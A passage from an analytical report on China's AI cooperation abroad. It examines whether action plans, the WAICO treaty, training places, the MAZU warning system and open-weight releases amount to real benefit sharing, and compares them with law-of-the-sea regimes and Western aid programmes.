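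Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely, and its meaning has shifted. In September 2024 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China would continue to provide "global public goods", such as support for AI development and capacity-building in developing countries, according to CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024). In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI itself "can be an international public good", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi applied the phrase to the technology rather than to China's help, and his sentence did not name a provider.

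In Chinese, the 2025 plan repeats Xi's cautious wording that AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good. The official English version states that AI is one. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the same line as "can also serve as". By July 2026, Xinhua was giving Xi's view in English as "AI should be an international public good". The "should be" wording is the most useful to a poorer country arguing for a share of AI's benefits, but it does not settle who would have to pay.

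Early interpretations of the phrase differed. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* saw it as a sign of China's growing commitment to helping the Global South build technical capacity and to sharing its knowledge of governance. ChinaTalk noted that international engagement was new in the 2025 readout and attributed Xi's emphasis on the Global South at least partly to competition. These interpretations are compatible, since a government can gain influence by helping other countries.

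Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, surveys China's work on AI as an "international public good". The survey, written for a research centre at Fudan University, includes some examples that fit the phrase well, such as a model for 31 Ugandan languages that a team in Uganda built on Alibaba's free Qwen 3. It also includes ordinary business, which implies that a Chinese company can provide an international public good simply by exporting. These business examples include Tencent's plan to invest more than $150 million in a Saudi cloud region, a drug-safety tool that AstraZeneca's Chinese arm built on Alibaba's technology, and self-driving trucks at the English port of Felixstowe.

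### Whether the plans direct anyone

China's domestic plans often work as instructions, so it is reasonable to expect more specific commitments from this action plan, even though it is not a contract. Still, governments publish such plans to set a direction and attract partners, and a foreign ministry would be unwise to promise money that other departments control.

The State Council's AI+ opinions are addressed to every provincial government and ministry. They call for the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments then write their own plans. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) opens with a notice telling districts and city departments to carry it out conscientiously, and aims for core AI industries worth more than RMB 250 billion by 2030.

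The closest comparison is a domestic plan for linking up computing power, because its Chinese title also calls it an "action plan" (行动计划), like the 2025 and 2026 plans for cooperation abroad. It sets goals for 2026 and 2028, and by 2028 public computing centres across China should largely be connected to a common standard. The NDRC's plan for cooperation abroad also mentions linking computing facilities, but gives no date. The domestic plan shows that Chinese officials can set deadlines in an action plan, so the lack of deadlines in the plans for cooperation abroad is probably deliberate.

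The texts of the 2023 initiative, the 2025 plan and the AI+ initiative don't direct any Chinese ministry to do anything. In the 2024 plan, the government set itself a deadline for the ten workshops but gave no budget. The 2026 plan assigns no work to any department, though one might have expected it to go furthest because the NDRC has a large role in domestic planning. The departments may have divided up the tasks in an internal document, as Chinese agencies often do. That would make delivery more likely, but foreign governments can't hold China to instructions they haven't seen.

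Chinese ministries have one public instruction relevant to AI cooperation abroad. The AI+ opinions, which ministries are expected to act on, list global cooperation among six priority fields. The goal for 2027 is only that the system for open cooperation on AI should keep improving, while the same paragraph sets the 70% target for AI use at home.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in the same week as China's 2025 plan. The American plan was clearer than China's about who should act, and named the departments responsible for many of the actions it recommended. On foreign access to AI, it recommended that the Commerce Department gather proposals from industry for packages of American chips, models and software to sell to allies.

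There may be another reason the 2026 plan doesn't say who will carry it out. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the NDRC published the plan alongside the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan never mentions the organisation. If Trivium is right, the organisation and its members would be responsible for the work, and China's obligations would depend on what it accepted by joining.

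## The treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, is an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China and 28 other countries founded by treaty in July 2026. A treaty creates legal duties, whereas governments can ignore a UN resolution and China can rewrite its own plans at any time. If China has accepted a legal duty to share AI's gains abroad, it is most likely in this treaty.

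### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reports that officials presented it as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital and intelligence divide. But its first task would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry, who said any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

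For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Preparations were still under way in June 2026 (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

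Signing a treaty mostly signals an intention. A country is normally bound only after it ratifies the treaty or confirms its consent in a similar way, and enough others have done the same for the treaty to enter into force. China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to do so on November 6, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The decision, which Beijing Daily reproduced, is one sentence long and contains no reservations.

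Russia followed within two weeks. The Russian outlet Vesti reported on November 18 that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the Russian foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government. There is no known announcement that the treaty has entered into force. On November 9, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it running.

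### Who joined

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan, who cites Reuters. Those countries total 28, so China is presumably the 29th. Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister or a senior minister to sign. Addamah (2026) reports in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* that Ethiopia's technology minister also signed.

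Another eight countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November Guo put the number of founding members at 38, so one more country must have joined in between.

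Thirty-eight countries is about a fifth of the UN's membership, and only a little over a quarter of the number that co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. But joining an organisation is a much bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution, and some governments may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union are not on the lists of signatories, so the treaty doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or smaller developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. China is the only member known to have a frontier developer. Among the other members, Russia probably comes closest. The Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models, but these are well behind the leading American and Chinese models, and Yandex started one of its 2025 models from the free weights of Alibaba's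 Qwen.

If the treaty imposed real sharing duties, nearly all of the burden would fall on China, the only member with large AI profits. The other 37 members would all be potential recipients with good reason to want a sharing clause, which could make one easier to agree on. But China wrote the proposal and hosts the organisation, and it had no need to accept a claim on its own companies that their American competitors would escape.

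### What is known about the text

No signatory is known to have published the agreement. Chinese law requires the Standing Committee's official gazette to print treaties that the committee ratifies, so the text should eventually appear there. For now, outsiders have to rely on official summaries. Three days after the signing, Xinhua listed the subjects the agreement covers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional body for communications ministries in the former Soviet Union, gives more detail on the organization's aims and functions.

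| Subject | What official summaries state |
|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai |
| Aims | More international cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI, "for the benefit of all humanity" |
| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open-source AI |
| Organs | The agreement covers them; no details |
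| Voting | The agreement sets a decision procedure; no details |
| Membership | The agreement covers it; no details |
| Funding | Not mentioned |
| Entry into force | Not mentioned |

Funding is the most important gap. If members must pay contributions that rise with national income or the size of their AI industry, China could already owe a good deal of money each year, but it may owe nothing if contributions are voluntary.

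China can write exact amounts into a founding treaty when it wants to, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched in 2015. The bank's articles set its capital at $100 billion and list each founding member's share. China took on $29.8 billion, a fifth payable in cash and the rest only if the bank needed it to meet its debts. The articles were public from the day they were signed. WAICO was never likely to involve sums of this size, because a forum for cooperation doesn't need capital to lend as a bank does.

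One clue about WAICO's powers is the way Russia joined. Under Russia's law on international treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement if it lets an international organisation take decisions that legally bind Russia, or if carrying it out would require changes to Russian law. The Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement by decree instead, so its lawyers evidently didn't think either condition applied.

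Chinese statements suggest the same. Xinhua reported that Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, told its members the agreement was consistent with the basic principles of Chinese law. Zhao supported ratification because it would build political trust, bring policies closer together, widen practical cooperation and help create a fair system of global AI governance. These reasons did not include dividing AI's gains. In July, Xinhua described the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not place "unnecessary constraints" (不必要的约束和限制) on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but the sentence was plainly meant to reassure governments that they would give up little freedom by joining. A duty to hand over part of a country's AI profits would be hard to reconcile with that reassurance.

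### The "dividends"

Guo made the most generous official statement about WAICO on November 9. According to Xinhua, he said China would push for the organisation to start work, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, to "let all countries share the opportunities and dividends that AI brings" (让各国分享人工智能带来的机遇和红利).

Guo's wording is closer to real benefit sharing than that of China's plans for cooperation abroad. He spoke of sharing AI's gains and used the verb 分享, which can mean dividing something up and appears in the Chinese legal term for benefit sharing. The plans mostly use the looser 共享.

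The word he used, 红利, implies less of a commitment than its English translation. It can mean a dividend paid to shareholders, but Chinese officials mostly use it for the advantages that come from favourable conditions, such as the "demographic dividend" of having many workers and few pensioners, which is not a payment to anyone. The word has been part of the case for WAICO since the start. In July 2025, China Daily gave the organisation's first goal as deepening cooperation on innovation and "releasing" the dividends of AI through a platform to match supply with demand. Like the matchmaking events in the 2025 plan, such a platform would mainly help buyers and sellers find each other.

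The three priorities that Xinhua set out for the organisation in July 2026 go slightly further. The first is capacity-building, which should make AI technology and services easier to obtain and "ensure" (确保) that developing countries benefit equally. "Ensure" means securing a result, not just making an effort. However, the word comes from a news agency's account of future work, based on unnamed sources. The methods listed are policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, none of which depends on what Chinese AI companies earn.

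The official summaries mention no obligation to share the dividends of AI. The unpublished text could contain one, but this seems unlikely, since both China and the new members would have good reason to publicize it. Ethiopia's ministry of innovation, for example, described joining as a sign of the country's commitment to AI and to international partnerships. According to Addamah, it did not mention any money, computing power or models that Ethiopia would receive.

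Chinese companies aren't known to be bound by anything in the agreement either. A treaty binds the states that join it. It normally reaches companies either by requiring those states to pass laws that their companies must obey, or by setting up an organisation that signs contracts with companies directly. Zhao mentioned no new law to carry out the agreement, and none of the summaries mentions contracts with developers. As far as outsiders can tell, Zhipu and Moonshot have the same obligations to foreigners as before July 2026.

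Like the treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Council of Europe's convention on AI doesn't oblige its members to share AI's economic gains. The convention, also a treaty, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign.

### How treaties on the sea share benefits

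China has accepted binding benefit-sharing clauses in the law of the sea. One requires a state to pay up to 7% of the value of the oil and minerals produced on its outer continental shelf. The rules for the deep seabed are a closer parallel to AI, because under them companies would provide the money.

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind. A company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state to mine them. Article 140 requires the Authority to provide for the equitable sharing of the financial benefits, with particular regard to developing countries.

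The original convention also set how much the companies would pay. A company could choose a simple charge on the value of the metals, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits from mining. The profit share rose in brackets, much like the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for AI almost forty years later. The brackets depended on the year's profit as a percentage of the company's spending on developing the mine, and the rates rose once the company had recovered its costs with interest.

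| Profit as a share of development costs | Rate before costs are recovered | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose a company had spent $1 billion on its mine and made a profit of $250 million in a year. Before recovering its costs, it would owe 35% of the first $100 million, 42.5% of the next $100 million and 50% of the last $50 million, for a total of $102.5 million. Once it had recovered them, it would owe half of its profit, or $125 million. These rates are much higher than those of the windfall clause, and they apply to ordinary profits as well as enormous ones.

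No company ever paid them. The United States refused to sign the convention, largely because of the mining rules, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. To bring them in, governments negotiated a second agreement in 1994 that replaced the brackets with principles. Payments must be fair to both the company and the Authority, and the rates must be within the range that mines on land pay. The 1994 agreement also cancelled a rule that could have forced mining companies to sell their technology to developing countries. Those countries are instead to look for it on the open market or through joint ventures. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still hasn't.

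The duty to share remained, but the amount was left to later negotiation. By the end of 2025 the Authority's members had not agreed on the rates, and no company had begun commercial mining under its rules.

The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which entered into force in January 2026, applies to genetic material from marine life outside national waters, such as a deep-sea sponge that a drug company could use to develop a medicine. Article 14 requires members to share money as well as non-monetary benefits such as samples, data and technology. Payments start before anyone has earned anything from the material, because each developed country must pay into a special fund every year, at 50% of its contribution to the agreement's general budget. A developed country assessed at $1 million for the budget owes the fund another $500,000.

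These payments continue until the members decide on a permanent system, which could include a percentage of sales. If they can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide. A country can delay the decision's effect on itself by up to four years. Members must also take measures so that companies and researchers under their jurisdiction share benefits as the agreement requires.

| Question | WAICO, as officially summarised | Deep-seabed rules | High-seas agreement |
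|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Member states | Member states, and mining companies by contract | Member states, which must see to it that their companies share |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing reported | Commercial mining | Use of genetic resources; for the yearly payment, being a developed member |
| What is shared? | Training, research and access, without amounts | Part of the proceeds, at rates still to be agreed | Samples, data, technology and money |
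| Who receives it? | Developing countries in general | Mankind, with particular regard to developing countries | Mainly developing countries, through a fund for the money |
| What makes it hold? | Unknown | The mining contract and a special court chamber | Binding dispute settlement and decisions by the members |

### China's view of paying

China's arguments about seabed payments have shifted as its interests have changed. When governments negotiated the convention in the 1970s, China had no seabed mining industry and sided with the developing countries that wanted strong rules on sharing. By 2025 it was sponsoring five exploration contracts, more than any other country. In its comments on the draft mining rules, China still supports the common heritage principle, but it also insists that payments must not overburden mining companies and cites the 1994 comparison with mines on land. African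 governments, which have no seabed mining companies, have objected that the rates under study would bring each country very little.

In the negotiations on the high seas agreement, many developing countries pressed for monetary payments. China was more cautious, and in the preparatory talks it prioritized non-monetary sharing, such as samples, information and training. It has nevertheless ratified the agreement. Only developed members owe the yearly payment, and China considers itself a developing country, so it can be a member without owing it.

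Both positions resemble China's offers on AI, which are generous with training and knowledge but do not mention profits. An AI treaty that copied the high-seas agreement word for word would probably leave China paying nothing at first, even though it has some of the world's strongest AI companies. To avoid this, drafters would need to base payments on the size of a country's AI industry, not on whether it is classed as developed or developing.

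### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody owns the deep seabed, so a country that mines it takes something that other countries can also claim. Zhipu, by contrast, built its models with its investors' money, on computers it bought or rented. Some people argue that AI companies also use a common resource, the world's writing, and the BRICS leaders' call for fair payment for data suggests a similar view. But no treaty recognises such a claim, and China would owe nothing under such a treaty unless it agreed to it.

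The Seabed Authority also issues contracts that mining companies need. Without one, a company has no secure right to its site, and banks are unlikely to lend it billions of dollars. WAICO isn't known to control anything that Moonshot needs to train or sell a model. Its members could change that by acting together, for example by reserving government contracts for developers that pay into a common fund. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil alone have about 750 million people, a market that a Chinese developer shut out of the United States would not want to lose. No official summary mentions such an arrangement, under which members would use an organisation that China founded to bargain with Chinese companies.

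The seabed rules are also a precedent for the idea that companies or countries should promise to share before anyone knows who will win. In 1982, long before commercial mining was possible, governments agreed on precise payment rates. The rates were dropped twelve years later without a single payment having been made, because the countries whose companies were most likely to pay wouldn't join. For AI, those countries are the United States and China, and only China is in WAICO.

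## Training, warning systems and infrastructure: promised and delivered

The Chinese government made its most specific offers of AI help the day after 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi (2026) promised that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. China would also develop AI application centres with six regional groupings: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, BRICS, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India.

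| Question | Training | MAZU | Centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | China | China | China |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing; the deadline is July 2031 | Nothing; same deadline | Nothing; same deadline |
| What is shared? | 5,000 places of unstated length | Use of a warning system | Presumably one centre per grouping, with no stated budget |
| Who receives it? | Developing countries | 30 countries, not named | Members of the six groupings |
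| What makes it hold? | Xi's public word | Xi's public word | Xi's public word |

These are benefit-sharing commitments, though small ones. The Chinese government has undertaken to pass on know-how and access by a set date, and two of the three offers include a number that anyone can check in 2031. But none of them depends on what Chinese AI earns, so the commitment would stay at 5,000 training places even if DeepSeek made a trillion dollars in 2028.

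A leader's public promise can legally bind a country. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looks for a clear intention to be bound, which an offer of seminar places is unlikely to show, and China doesn't accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Xi's prestige probably matters more, because Chinese officials have a strong incentive to meet a figure he announced in person.

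### How much 5,000 places is

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. Eight well-chosen officials could make a difference to a small ministry in Vanuatu, but not to Nigeria, with well over 200 million people. The number is also modest by China's own standards. At a 2024 summit with African leaders, China promised Africa alone 60,000 training places in various subjects over three years.

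Some of the 5,000 places may not be new. In January 2026, *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'* (Zhao, 2026) reported that the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather agency, would train 2,000 people over three years and fund 100 scholarships and 50 visiting scholars. If the government counts those trainees toward Xi's total, only 3,000 places are new.

No budget for the places is public. If each cost $10,000, enough for flights, lodging and a few weeks of teaching, the whole offer would cost $50 million, or $10 million a year. China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The annual training cost would be about six cents for every $1,000 of that. Even if every place were a year of postgraduate study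 at $50,000, the figure would rise only to 29 cents.

This comparison makes the offer look less generous than it is, because industry output roughly measures companies' sales, not the profit left after they pay for chips, electricity and staff. Zhipu's subscription sales count toward the total, although the company lost more than twice its revenue in the first half of 2026. The total can also count some sales twice, for example when a cloud company sells computing time to a developer that then sells access to a model.

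The offer is small, but there isn't yet a Chinese windfall to share, and the windfall clause wouldn't require much at this stage either. If the entire $175 billion were one company's profit, that company would owe 1% of the part above $126 billion, or about $490 million a year. If the same sum were split among thousands of companies, many of them unprofitable, no company would owe anything.

### The workshops so far

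On September 7, less than two months after the speech, the foreign ministry opened a workshop at Peking University that its spokesperson Mao Ning described as a first step toward the 5,000 places, Legal Daily reported. The workshop lasted six days and drew representatives from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). If each country sent two people, China would need 13 or 14 such workshops a year to reach 1,000 places.

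Yicai called it the fourth workshop in the series. In 2024 China promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, the only earlier promise with both a number and a date. The series alone falls short of ten, so China can have kept that promise only if other courses count, such as those the weather agency runs. Counting them would be fair, since the promise didn't specify who would hold the workshops and seminars. The government published a progress report on the 2024 plan in October 2026, but foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun's remarks in People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) contain no figures from it.

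The best figure for people trained comes from weather forecasting. China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions have attended courses in China on early warning since 2024. That is roughly 400 a year in one specialised field, so China should be able to train 1,000 a year across all of AI.

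The effect of a week's training in Beijing is harder to judge. At the opening of the September workshop, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, said that capacity-building was not one side giving to the other, and that developing countries needed the basic capabilities to develop on their own. In his 2025 study of funding for AI capacity, Guterres similarly warned that countries without such capabilities could end up as mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or as suppliers of raw materials for it. A six-day course can introduce officials to the subject and to Chinese companies, but it can't produce engineers. In China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026), participants said that their countries also wanted infrastructure and AI models, which a training course doesn't provide.

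### What MAZU does

The CMA launched MAZU in July 2025 as a contribution to the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, which aims to cover everyone on Earth with a warning system by the end of 2027. MAZU is named after a Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors, and the letters also stand for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal".

The system collects images from China's Fengyun weather satellites and readings from ground stations. It shows forecasts from Chinese AI models next to conventional ones from China, Europe, the United States, Japan and Germany, so forecasters can see where they differ. Another module estimates how the weather will affect crops, roads or fishing boats. The local weather service still decides whether to warn the public. *At MAZU's 'birthplace'* (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026) notes that users of the cloud version don't need their own computing power or storage,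 which matters a great deal to a weather service with little money.

China supplies the system in three forms. The cloud version runs on Chinese-managed servers, including nodes in Singapore and Cairo. A customised version adds local data and functions, such as radar readings in Pakistan and warnings in Arabic in Jordan. The newest is a box of hardware and software that can run by itself, according to China Economic Net's *China's MAZU All-in-One Box Makes Global Debut at COP31 Forum* (2026). China could cut off the cloud version at any time, as any provider can with a service it hosts. A country with a box could keep using it for a while, though its forecasts would get worse without new satellite data.

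| Country | What China delivered | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | City warning system, in operation from December 2025 | July 2025 |
| Mongolia | City warning system | July 2025 |
| Jordan | Customised version | April 2026 |
| Sri Lanka | Customised version | April 2026 |
| Djibouti | Upgrade, with forecasts for areas 3 km across instead of 9 km | July 2026 |
| Nepal | Cloud trial, then a customised version | August and September 2026 |
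| Sri Lanka | Box, due to enter service by the end of 2026 | November 2026 |

An avalanche of ice and rock on August 26 sent a deadly flow of debris through Nepal's border region. Three days later, the agency had given Nepalese forecasters a trial version of the MAZU early warning system, which they used during the rescue, according to Chu and Zhang (2026), in *China delivers customized version of MAZU intelligent meteorological early warning system*.

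### Whether 30 countries is a demanding target

By October 2026, eight countries had MAZU in place, according to China Economic Net: the five in the table above, plus Ethiopia, Pakistan and the Solomon Islands. Over 50 others had tried the cloud version. *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) distinguishes the countries that use the full system in daily operations from those that have tested the cloud version.

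In the English version of his promise, Xi said China would "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU. Xinhua's Chinese wording is 落地应用, roughly "put into practical use on the ground", which fits deployment much better than a cloud trial. If trials counted, China would have met the target before Xi announced it, because 40 countries had already tested the cloud version by July. If the target means deployment, China has 22 countries to go, assuming that the first eight count. It deployed the system in those eight in about 15 months, and at that pace would reach 30 in the first half of 2030, more than a year early.

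The Shanghai government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025) describes the first deliveries, to Djibouti and Mongolia, as donations. The terms for the other six countries are not public. It is also unclear who will pay for repairs and upgrades in ten years, when a donated system can become a burden.

China also benefits from MAZU. One module predicts which goods on freight trains between China and Europe the weather could spoil, such as chocolates travelling from Moscow to Chongqing. This doesn't make MAZU less useful to Pakistan, but it helps explain why the weather agency might keep the system running after the publicity has faded.

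### Evidence that the warnings work

Nobody has published a measured result from any of the eight countries. The evidence consists of users' statements, mostly in Chinese state media. Furrukh Bashir of the Pakistan Meteorological Department told Lin and colleagues that MAZU gave the authorities extra days to organise evacuations during the 2026 monsoon. In China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026), Ruben Wamuni, a forecaster in Papua New Guinea, said the Chinese AI model had correctly predicted how Cyclone Maila's winds would strengthen and weaken over the capital in April. Uganda's weather service sent Shanghai a letter of thanks.

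These professionals are describing their own work, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But a state newspaper is likely to choose satisfied users to interview, and a letter of thanks doesn't show how many warnings were false alarms. A proper test would compare the system's warnings with what happened and with the warnings the country would have issued without it.

The precise gains Zhao reports come from Ningbo-Zhoushan, a port in eastern China. According to the port, an early-warning platform added an estimated 98 hours of working time in 2024 and brought economic benefits of 370 million yuan. The local weather bureau developed the platform, and the port has far better data and equipment than most MAZU users, so the figures are weak evidence of MAZU's benefits in Ethiopia. Pan Jinjun, the CMA's chief engineer, said that AI models have few examples of extreme weather to learn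 from and must become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them.

Google's free river flood forecasts, which covered more than 100 countries by late 2024, are a useful benchmark. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers tested the model against past floods and found that its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading existing system's same-day estimates. Google was testing its own model, but it published the method and results so other scientists could check them. The CMA could publish a similar test of MAZU at little cost.

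### The centres

The promise of application centres is the vaguest of the three. The six groupings have more than 100 members between them, and some countries, such as Egypt, belong to several. Xi did not say where the centres would be, what equipment they would have or who would pay the staff. Some may build on existing AI centres. China launched one for BRICS countries in 2024 and has another for Southeast Asia in the southern city of Nanning.

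The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which Fudan University opened in July 2025, has operated long enough to give some idea of what to expect, although its main subject is governance. The centre's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) lists outputs including an AI tool for reviewing research ethics, an index of AI governance in 40 economies, a journal and several reports. The centre has also helped to design the UN-backed network of AI centres that it belongs to.

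At the centre's forum in July, Chuor Porchourng, a Cambodian researcher, pointed to a lack of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of quickly producing good material in local languages. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, from a digital university in Senegal, wanted developing countries to become better at negotiating, so that they could deal with stronger countries as equals. An index does little about infrastructure, bias or local-language material, though it might help countries negotiate. Alibaba's cloud business co-organised the forum, and an application centre of this kind could easily end up promoting Chinese products as well as teaching people.

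### Gifts, loans and sales

Data centres and computing power cost far more than seminars, and China mostly provides infrastructure abroad through loans or sales. There is no publicly known case of the Chinese government giving another country a stated amount of AI computing power.

Kenya's data centre is a typical loan-financed project. In 2019 Kenya agreed a package with Huawei worth about $170 million, which included a data centre in Konza, a new technology city near Nairobi. China financed the package with a concessional loan, which has easier terms than a commercial bank would offer. Senegal's government data centre, which opened in 2021, also combined a Chinese loan with Huawei equipment. In both cases the borrower gets the facility but must repay the loan, as with Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi. Neither data centre was built specifically for AI, but a government could run AI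 on this sort of infrastructure.

AidData, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has tracked individual Chinese development projects using official documents, debt records and news reports. In a 2021 study, it found that China lent 31 dollars for every dollar it gave in grants during the early Belt and Road years. A typical Chinese loan carried 4.2% interest and ran for less than ten years, while a typical loan from rich countries' aid agencies and international lenders carried 1.1% interest and ran for 28 years.

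A government that borrowed $100 million for a data centre at 4.2%, and repaid it in ten equal yearly instalments plus interest, would pay about $23 million in interest. On the easier terms it would pay about $16 million over 28 years. The longer period matters more than the lower total, because computer hardware is out of date within a few years and the government can spread the cost over a time when it may be richer. Concessional loans such as Kenya's are cheaper than the Chinese average, so part of their value is a gift.

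Sales are simpler. When a Chinese cloud company opens a data centre in Saudi Arabia or Egypt, customers there pay for faster service. The planning agency's yearly collection of success stories doesn't help readers tell the three kinds of deal apart, although China Daily reported that the 2026 edition covers more countries and uses than earlier ones.

Independent counts exist only for the lending. AidData and a team at Boston University have used many sources to build databases of Chinese loans, which a finance ministry or journalist can compare with official debt figures. Both databases lag by a year or more, and neither was designed to track AI. Only the Chinese government counts training places and MAZU systems. Its figures are probably right about simple events such as deliveries, since Nepal's government would know if a system had never arrived. They are weaker evidence of whether anyone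 still uses a system a year later, or whether a trainee went on to work in AI.

### American and British programmes

Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, quote a consultant who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure AI supply chains among partners such as Japan and Britain. Pax Silica is a poor match for offers of training to developing countries, which are closer to two earlier aid programmes.

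In September 2024 the US State Department announced a partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partners promised more than $100 million in total to give developing countries access to models, computing credits, training and local data. Unlike Xi's offers, this one named the companies involved and stated a total amount. The partnership did not last in its original form. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and closed USAID, the main American aid agency, that year. There is no known public account of what the eight companies delivered.

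Britain, Canada and other funders announced an £80 million programme, AI for Development, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It was to support at least eight AI laboratories at African universities and help at least ten countries write rules for AI. A university laboratory can train students for decades, so the programme offers deeper training than a week-long seminar, though in fewer countries. Political decisions could also reduce its funding. In February 2025 the British government decided to cut its overall aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

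| | Xi's offers, 2026 | US partnership, 2024 | AI for Development, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Chinese government | US government and eight companies | Britain, Canada and other funders |
| Stated amount | None in money; 5,000 places and 30 countries | Over $100 million | £80 million |
| Main help | Training, weather warnings, centres | Models, computing credits, training, data | University laboratories, advice on rules |
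| Tied to AI profits? | No | No | No |

None of these sums is large for the industry. In its latest quarter, Nvidia earned $100 million about every three and a half hours. China's offers may prove more dependable, because Xi is likely to be in power for much of the five years, while the American programme lost its sponsor within months. The British programme is easier to check, because Britain and other members of the OECD's aid committee report their aid project by project to a public database, where researchers can look up what a programme spent. China is not a member and doesn't report to the database.

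## Open-weight releases and the export rules proposed in 2026

Free model downloads have probably done more for people outside China than all of Beijing's training courses and weather-warning systems. Anyone with suitable computers can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or many of Alibaba's Qwen models, run them without paying the developer, adapt them and sell products built on them. The companies pay for the training. None of them promised to release these models, and each could decide not to release its next one.

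### How widely people use Chinese models

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, an American website. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads there, slightly more than American developers, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. That September, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one copy can serve a million people and automated systems may fetch the same file many times. They also don't show who benefits in which country.

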